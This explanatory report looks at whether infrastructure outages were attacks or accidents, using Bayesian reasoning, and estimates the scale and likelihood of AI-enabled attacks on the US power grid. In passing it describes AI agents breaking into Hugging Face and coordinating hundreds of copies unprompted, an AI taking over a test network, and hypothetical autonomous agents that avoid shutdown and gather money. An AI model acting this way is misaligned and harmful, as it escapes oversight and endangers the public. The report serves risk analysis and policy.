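Contractors' mistakes therefore caused both nationwide halts since 2001. Two cases can't establish a rate, but smaller failures in the same network fit the pattern. Hanson reports that a 2009 outage that delayed 820 flights began with a router misconfigured by a technician from one of L3Harris's predecessors. In September 2025, flights stopped for about five hours at two Dallas airports. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* attributes the Dallas stoppage to two cut cables and L3Harris's failure to make sure the backups worked.

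People can also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack by misreading the evidence. In November 2011 a state intelligence centre in Illinois reported that hackers had got into the control system of a small water utility near Springfield and burnt out a pump. The centre based its report on computer logs that showed a login from Russia five months earlier. The report leaked within days, and newspapers described what would have been the first foreign cyberattack to damage an American utility.

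The person in Russia was Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. He was on a family holiday in June when the utility asked him to look at some data, so he logged in with his own username. The pump broke down months later for unrelated reasons. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security found no sign of an intrusion. Kim Zetter reported in Wired that nobody had phoned Mimlitz before the centre issued its report, although his username was in the logs beside the Russian address.

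The logs were accurate, but the analysts were wrong to assume that a login from Russia must be hostile, and then to link it to a pump that failed five months later. Pumps often fail, and a utility that searches months of records will nearly always find something odd that happened before a failure.

### How to update from a base rate

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the base rate with what investigators find:

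posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the base rate gives a 5 per cent chance of an attack, the prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if there was an attack, divided by the chance of seeing it if there wasn't. A ratio above 1 makes an attack more likely, and one below 1 makes it less likely. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

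The ground stop is a good example. All the numbers in this example are invented, including the 5 per cent starting point. It is set somewhat below ENISA's 8 per cent for malicious telecom outages because ENISA's figure includes physical sabotage.

| Evidence | Chance if an attack | Chance if an ordinary failure | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technician was working on the equipment where the flood began | 5% | 50% | 0.1 |
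| A second router, in another state, began flooding at the same time | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Intelligence agencies saw no trace of an intruder | 30% | 90% | 0.33 |

The three ratios multiply to 0.1. The odds of an attack therefore fall from 1:19 to 1:190, which lowers its probability from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Somebody who started at 20 per cent would end at about 2.4 per cent.

The order in which the evidence arrives affects the estimates made along the way, but not the final one. Someone who had heard only about the second router would have been right to become more suspicious and raise the estimate from 5 to about 14 per cent. The technician's presence then outweighs the evidence of the second router.

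Suppose that investigators take the Arkansas router apart and find hidden code designed to flood the network. They might have a 50 per cent chance of finding such code after an attack and a 0.1 per cent chance after an accident, a ratio of 500. The estimated probability of an attack would then rise from 0.5 per cent to about 72 per cent. Investigators can therefore recognise a real attack despite the low base rate, but they should require strong evidence.

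We can multiply the ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether there was an attack. That is doubtful for the second router, which was on the same network as the first, because one flood could have set off the other. If so, a second flood would be almost as likely after an accident as after an attack, its ratio would be close to 1, and the final estimate would fall below 0.2 per cent.

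### What should change the estimate

Malware is strong evidence that an attack caused a failure only if it could have caused that failure. Many office computers carry ordinary malware, so investigators who search a large utility after any outage have a fair chance of finding some. Malware that sends commands to circuit breakers is much stronger evidence, because its presence has no innocent explanation.

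Logs are often the best evidence of whether a failure was an attack, particularly if they record commands that no operator sent. But they can mislead investigators about who used an account. An intruder with a stolen password looks like an employee, and the Illinois case shows that the opposite mistake is also possible. The simplest check is to ask the account's owner whether they used it at the time.

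Places that fail at the same time usually have more in common than people realise. Millions of computers crashed together in July 2024 because they shared one security program, and 17 control centres faltered together in November 2026 because they shared one network. Simultaneous failures are suspicious if the places have nothing in common. For example, if two power companies with different suppliers, different equipment and no connection to each other lost their controls in the same minute, an attack would be a much better explanation than an accident.

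By that standard, the Microsoft outage was weak evidence of anything. The two failures were a day apart, in separate systems, and each had its own documented cause. Coincidences like this are also common. If 20 outages a year are big enough to make headlines and they occur at random, about one pair a year will fall within 24 hours of each other. (The 20 is invented, but the real number is unlikely to be much smaller.)

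Some widely quoted evidence is about as likely to appear after an accident as after an attack. Officials say they are "not ruling out anything" in both cases. Hindustan Times' *Trump says ageing aviation system likely behind FAA ground stop, not cyberattack* reports that on the first night the president doubted an attack partly because no group had claimed responsibility. The lack of a claim should lower the estimated probability of an attack only slightly, because governments rarely admit to their cyberattacks. A claim of responsibility is also weak evidence, because activists exaggerate. Rumours on social media are even weaker, because they appear after nearly every outage. When a fault grounded United Airlines' flights in August 2025, people immediately asked, without evidence, whether hackers were responsible, as Hindustan Times' *United Airlines system hacked?* reports.

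Even proof of an attack would not show whether AI had played a part. The best evidence of that would probably be the model developer's own records, as in the GTG-1002 case.

### Where base rates mislead

The figures from NERC, ENISA and Waterfall Security all describe 2024 or earlier, and the base rates they give are a good guide only while the conditions that produced them last. They predate April 2026, when an AI model first finished AISI's simulated corporate attack, and the July 2026 attack on more than 30 American water utilities. MRO, which oversees grid reliability in part of central North America, rates the threat from hostile states as high in its *2026 Regional Risk Assessment*, citing Chinese hackers who have established themselves in critical infrastructure and Russian attacks on European grids.

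Attackers also adapt, unlike the weather. Burying cables reduces storm damage without making storms more likely to strike somewhere else, but an attacker who fails at one utility can move on to a weaker one or wait for the coldest week of the year.

A clean record is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Suppose a country has gone 20 years without a major blackout from a cyberattack. If the chance of one had been 14 per cent every year, the country would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 20 years without one. The record makes an annual chance much higher than 14 per cent implausible, but we can't tell from it whether to expect one such blackout in ten years or one in a thousand. The record is even weaker evidence if the risk has changed in the meantime.

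Some attacks never enter the statistics because people take them for accidents. A petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down unexpectedly in June 2017, and engineers concluded that a safety controller had malfunctioned. After the plant shut down again in August, investigators discovered that intruders had planted malicious code, which researchers named Triton, in the controllers meant to prevent explosions and gas leaks. Without the second shutdown, the first might still count as a mechanical fault. Iranian engineers likewise spent months replacing uranium centrifuges before anyone discovered Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that was destroying them.

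People can also mistake an attack for an ordinary failure. A missed attack may get neither the wide attention nor the later correction that a false alarm gets, so the famous cases probably give a misleading idea of which error is more common.

Finally, malicious acts could cause a small share of outages but a large share of the harm. Suppose they cause 1 per cent of outages, with each leading to 50 times as many lost person-hours as an ordinary outage. They would then account for about a third of all the hours lost. The known attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016 were small compared with a bad storm, but two attacks are little evidence of how large one could be. A $100 billion blackout would be far larger than any in the outage records for these years.

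## How large an AI-enabled attack could be, and how likely

A cyberattack on the US power grid would have to leave around 100 million people without electricity for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage, according to *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. No known cyberattack on a grid has come close to this. An attack a tenth as costly is much easier to imagine, because accidents have already caused blackouts of almost that size. Any probability for either is little better than a guess, and depends mostly on how quickly attacks are assumed to become rarer as they get larger.

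### What a $100 billion blackout would take

An imagined attack that cut power to 100 million people for a week would cause 16.8 billion person-hours of lost power. That is about 10,000 times the middle estimate of 1.7 million for the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, which matches GovAI's figure of four orders of magnitude. Using the low and high estimates for Ukraine, it would be 28,000 or 5,000 times larger. The imagined attack would also be about 30 times the size of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

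GovAI considers two ways an attacker might do this. One is to physically damage critical equipment. *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, a forum post about a similar scenario, explains that large transformers and generators take months to manufacture, and that few spares exist because each unit is customised for its site.

The other way is to start a cascading blackout and then keep the power off. A grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. If a lot of generation or demand suddenly disappears, protective relays disconnect equipment to prevent damage, which can unbalance the grid further and trip more relays. A whole region can lose power in seconds. But a cascade mostly leaves the equipment intact, and operators can usually restore power within about a day, so the attacker would have to obstruct them for the rest of the week.

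GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck on either route. This makes the risk harder to monitor, because developers have no single skill to test for as a warning sign. The main constraint seems to be the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

Coordination is hard partly because the intrusions must stay secret. Suppose each intrusion has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered before the day of the attack, and that one discovery is enough to alert every utility. An attacker with 50 intrusions has a 61 per cent chance of keeping them all hidden, while an attacker with 500 has a chance below 1 per cent. (The 1 per cent discovery rate is invented, and real discoveries wouldn't be independent.) One discovery might not alert every utility, though. Warnings must spread quickly for one company's discovery to protect the whole industry, and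 the Council on Foreign Relations described efforts to achieve this as in their infancy.

AI could loosen this constraint, because copying an agent is much cheaper than training another skilled hacker. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face divided the work among hundreds of participants without anyone telling them to. However, they were all attacking the same company and didn't have to strike at an agreed time. Keeping intrusions hidden at a hundred utilities with different equipment is much harder.

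### Lloyd's imaginary blackout

The best-known scenario of this kind dates from 2015, before AI agents existed. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies imagined hackers destabilising the grid in the north-eastern United States. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* describes 93 million people losing power in 15 states and Washington, DC. Losses in the scenario reach as much as $1 trillion, with possibly more than $70 billion in insurance claims. Lloyd's wanted to help insurers understand an extreme event and wasn't predicting one.

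People quote very different totals from this scenario. The basic version costs $243 billion and the extreme one more than $1 trillion, according to IT Brief New Zealand. In a middle version, malware damages 50 generators and the whole grid in the region fails. Half the power returns within three days and 90 per cent within 21 days. This version costs $544 billion, but only $130 billion of that is direct loss, according to *Electric Grid Cyberattack*. The rest is the effect on the wider economy over the following five years.

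The direct loss is close to that in GovAI's scenario. If power returns at a steady rate between those dates, an average of 75 per cent of the 93 million people have no power for the first three days, and 30 per cent for the next 18. That is 5 billion plus 12 billion person-hours, or about 17 billion in total.

The table compares both scenarios with two real accidents. The August 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and the table uses an assumed average outage of 24 hours.

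| Event | Person-hours without power | Cost | Cost per person-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 550 million | €1.6–4.5 billion | €3–8 |
| United States and Canada, 2003 | 1.2 billion | $4–10 billion | $3–8 |
| GovAI's scenario | 16.8 billion | $100 billion | $6 |
| Lloyd's middle scenario | 17 billion | $130 billion (direct) | $8 |

The costs per person-hour are similar enough to suggest that $100 billion is a reasonable cost estimate for an outage of that size, but the similarity is not evidence that such an outage is likely.

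Lloyd's had specialists review whether the attack was plausible, but for security reasons it published only a superficial account of the method, so outsiders can't check its plausibility themselves. *Electric Grid Cyberattack* accepts the economic figures as a starting point but calls attacks on this scale highly improbable. The attackers would have to strike when demand was high and spare capacity was low. Even then, operators might restore power within 24 hours using reserves and undamaged equipment.

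The scenario would also require a very large operation. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that only 10 per cent of the targeted generators had to fail, so if 50 failed, the attackers must have targeted about 500.

### Why $10 billion may be a better threshold

AI developers often tie burdensome precautions, such as restricting access, to capability thresholds like OpenAI's Critical rating. GovAI concludes that a $100 billion grid attack is a poor threshold for such precautions, for reasons that depend on the attacker.

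A model that let a fairly unskilled group black out 100 million people would probably pose more serious dangers in other areas. Those dangers should already have prompted the precautions, so the grid threshold would add little.

The most capable states may already be able to mount such an attack. Outside a war, what holds them back seems to be fear of retaliation or escalation, which a better model wouldn't remove. GovAI therefore considers the effect of AI on this part of the risk unclear. (The argument is weaker in wartime, when a government may care less about escalation and speed may matter more.)

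GovAI judges that a $10 billion attack would be qualitatively easier than the larger one. At $6 per person-hour, it would mean about 1.7 billion person-hours without power, such as 70 million people losing power for a day. The accidental blackout of 2003 came fairly close to that. The smaller attack might need only to start a cascade, while the larger one would also need to prevent recovery for days. More groups could therefore become able to carry out the smaller attack, and sooner, so a threshold at this level has a better chance of giving a useful warning.

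### Multiplying out the risk

A threshold depends on what a model can do, but the danger also depends on how many people would use it and how often they would succeed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combine these in one calculation:

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

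Their most detailed example is ransomware against small companies, before any help from AI. They estimate that 10 criminal groups of a certain size each make 200 attempts a year, and that 6.4 per cent of attempts succeed, each costing the victim about $0.8 million. That comes to 128 successful attacks and about $102 million in losses a year. They calculated the 6.4 per cent by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, such as 65 per cent for moving through the network.

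Murray and colleagues then asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if an AI system could solve particular hacking problems, ranging from easy to hard. The experts discussed their answers and estimated again. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the range each expert considered plausible to produce a range for the total.

Two of their nine models concern sabotage of electricity companies by highly capable state hackers:

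| | Small utility | Large utility |
|---|---|---|
| Customers served | About 500,000 | 7–9 million |
| Customers who lose power | Tens of thousands | About 1 million |
| Attackers' aim | A regional outage of hours to days | Billions of dollars in direct losses |

In both models the attackers want to do harm without provoking all-out retaliation.

The human experts worked only on the ransomware model. For the other models, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. According to the simulated experts, the AI of late 2025 couldn't yet help much with sophisticated break-ins at a large utility, but a system that could solve the hardest problems in the two sets of tests used would help substantially.

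As AI improved, the number of attackers targeting large utilities grew faster than the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks on large utilities grew more slowly. If that is right, AI would encourage more teams to try to cause a big blackout, while most of the additional successful attacks would still be against small companies.

The estimates for late 2025 assume a model that solves 55 per cent of Cybench, one of the two sets of tests, but by November 2025 the best score was already 82 per cent.

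These estimates are very uncertain. The simulated experts' estimates of how many ransomware groups there would be with the help of late-2025 AI mostly ranged from 4 to 58. Humans' estimates of the added ransomware risk were sometimes more than ten times higher than the simulated experts' estimates. The simulated experts may have underestimated sabotage in the same way, but no human panel estimated it. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

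Multiplying the factors makes this worse, because someone who overestimates all four by 50 per cent ends up with a loss estimate five times too high. The ransomware model can at least be checked against reported payments. Scaled up to all such criminals, it implies about $600 million a year in ransom payments, and the reported total for 2024 was $813 million.

There is no such check for sabotage. If five state teams each attacked a large utility once every two years, succeeded 2 per cent of the time and did $2 billion of damage with each success, the expected loss would be 5 × 0.5 × 0.02 × $2 billion, or $100 million a year.

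That is almost the same as the ransomware figure, but ransomware causes small losses every year, while sabotage causes a loss about once in 20 years. Ten years without a successful sabotage attack would be unsurprising whether the true success rate was 0.2 per cent or 4 per cent, although the expected loss is 20 times as large at the higher rate.

Even $2 billion may be too high for the large-utility attack. A million customers is about 2.5 million people, so at $6 per person per hour, the outage would have to last five and a half days to cost that much, whereas engineers in Ukraine closed the breakers by hand within hours.

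### The argument from past damages

A simpler approach is to look at what cyberattacks have cost so far. John Halstead, a research fellow at GovAI, said in Transformer's 2025 article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that past damages don't seem very big "in the grand scheme of things". NotPetya, a destructive 2017 worm and possibly the costliest cyberattack in history, cost about $10 billion. Halstead added that very large attacks more often cost hundreds of millions.

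There is good reason to doubt that a $100 billion attack will happen soon. Attackers have had decades to try, and the most damaging attack so far caused $10 billion in losses.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, objected in the same article that nobody has used systems like these before, so there is no database from which to calculate the risk. People may therefore feel safer than they are. Her objection weakens any estimate based on the past, including a frightening one, but it doesn't show that the risk is high.

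The largest attack so far is also a poor upper limit on future attacks, even if conditions stay the same. If the coming years bring as many serious attacks as all of history so far, there is a 50 per cent chance that at least one will be larger than any before it. Conditions were already changing before AI agents arrived. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund finding that the size of extreme cyber losses had quadrupled since 2017.

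The events of 2026 weakened the sceptics' view of AI's abilities more than their view of damages. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, told Transformer in 2025 that the results of telling an AI to break into a network "aren't great". By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over AISI's hardened but undefended network in all 12 of its completed runs, given only the objective. Halstead had said that getting into the most secure systems would require AI very close to artificial general intelligence, which can match people at most intellectual work.

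AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* reports suspicions that Iranian hackers used AI to attack American and British infrastructure. The damage was far less than NotPetya's, and the British power plant they are suspected of stopping was too small to matter to the country's electricity supply.

Halstead doesn't appear to have said publicly whether the events of 2026 changed his mind. Schneier had already expected AI to get better at attacking. He called the interim "kind of scary" but thought defenders would benefit more in the long run, because they can fix the flaws that AI finds.

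### What forecasters expect

Prominent forecasts tend to be vague about probability. In February 2026, Axios' *The Big One* asked seven former officials and security experts about a major AI-enabled attack. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was sure that an attack of unprecedented scale would come, perhaps in one year or five. He didn't define the scale, so people could later disagree about whether he was right.

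The others mostly discussed what form an attack might take. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expected an attack on a few specific targets or one industry, because it makes no sense for an attacker to use up its best tools on everything. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* instead opens with a scene in which power, banking, telephones and flights all fail in 2030. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, suggested that a state that had already hacked into food or water systems could cause an outage by losing control of its AI agent. Axios found that the group generally considered accidental escalation at least as likely as a deliberate strike.

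Companies that sell protection against cyberattacks offer more precise figures. Centrii, which assesses cyber risk for energy companies, modelled an attack on the batteries that support the Texas grid. It estimated that compromising 5.4 per cent of them could affect 30 million people and cost $12 billion to $65 billion, according to Batteries International. At $6 per person per hour, that implies an outage of about 3 to 15 days, so the estimate depends on a slow recovery.

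Centrii estimates that bringing the batteries up to a recognised security standard would cost $0.8 billion to $2.8 billion. To pay for itself, the work would have to reduce the chance of the attack during its lifetime by between just over 1 percentage point, assuming the lowest cost and highest damage, and 23 points, assuming the highest cost and lowest damage. Centrii benefits if customers believe the lower figure. Its estimate isn't necessarily wrong, but a grid operator should get the probability of the attack from another source.

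Another kind of forecast projects the trend in AI ability forward. The systems that would matter most, sometimes called highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, would run campaigns against well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision. Besides hacking, they would have to maintain their own computers, coordinate many copies of themselves, get money and avoid shutdown. They could give a mid-level criminal gang abilities that only leading intelligence agencies have today.

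In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could reliably solve AISI's longest task, which takes an expert 12 hours. Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours, which is 6.4 doublings from 12. If the length of task that models can solve doubles every 4.7 months, it would reach 1,040 hours around October 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every 8 months, that would happen in the summer of 2030.

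These dates are rough. The model may already have been able to handle tasks longer than 12 hours, which would make the dates earlier. But a six-month campaign against defenders who fight back is harder than a very long test, and the trend may not continue that far. The dates also only estimate when AI systems could carry out such an attack. Somebody would still have to order it, or an agent would have to start it without being told to.

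### One rare disaster against many ordinary failures

The average American loses power for roughly five hours in a typical year, counting outages from major storms. That comes to 1.7 billion person-hours across 340 million people. GovAI's scenario would cause as many person-hours of lost power in a week as ordinary outages cause in about ten years. If such an attack had a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, its expected yearly loss would equal that of all ordinary outages. At 1 per cent it would be a tenth as much, and at 0.1 per cent a hundredth.

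Smaller attacks count too, so the total depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger. Suppose attacks at least as large as the 2015 one in Ukraine hit the US grid once a decade, and none can exceed GovAI's scenario. That scenario is 10,000 times larger than the Ukrainian attack, or four tenfold steps. If each step makes attacks ten times rarer, one in 10,000 of them is that large. If each step makes them only three times rarer, one in 81 is.

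| Each tenfold increase in size makes attacks | Attack of GovAI's size, if one Ukraine-sized or larger attack happens per decade | Expected person-hours lost per year, at one per decade | The same, at one per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times rarer | Once in 100,000 years | 2 million | 17 million |
| 3 times rarer | Once in 810 years | 40 million | 400 million |
| 2 times rarer | Once in 160 years | 150 million | 1.5 billion |

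(The calculation uses a power law, in which the chance that an attack exceeds a size *s* is (1.7 million ÷ *s*) to the power *a*. The three rows have *a* equal to 1, 0.48 and 0.30.)

The expected loss ranges from about 0.1 per cent to almost 90 per cent of the loss from ordinary outages. We can't tell from the historical record which row is right, because the two known attacks on Ukraine's grid were of similar size and nothing larger has happened.

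Ordinary failures are occasionally very large too. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites an estimate of $90 billion for the damage from Hurricane Maria, which left parts of Puerto Rico without electricity for months in 2017. Much of that was damage to buildings, so the figure covers more than the blackout. But if the island's 3.3 million people went without power for an average of 80 days, they lost about 6.3 billion person-hours of electricity, more than a third of the loss in GovAI's scenario. Comparing the worst imaginable attack with an average year of weather therefore understates the damage weather can do.

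Outages with the same total person-hours can also do different amounts of harm, and a week-long blackout would probably do more than ten years of short ones. Most households can cope with five hours without power once a year. After several days, backup generators run out of fuel, water pumps stop and hospitals struggle. If 100 million people are affected, few unaffected places are close enough to send help.

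An AI model that makes single intrusions easier would mostly make attacks more frequent, moving the estimate across the table from one attack per decade towards one per year. A model that can coordinate a hundred hidden intrusions would make the largest attacks more common relative to small ones, moving the estimate down the table. If GovAI is right that coordination is the main constraint, we would learn more about the chance of a catastrophe by testing how well agents work together across many separate targets than by running another test on a single network.
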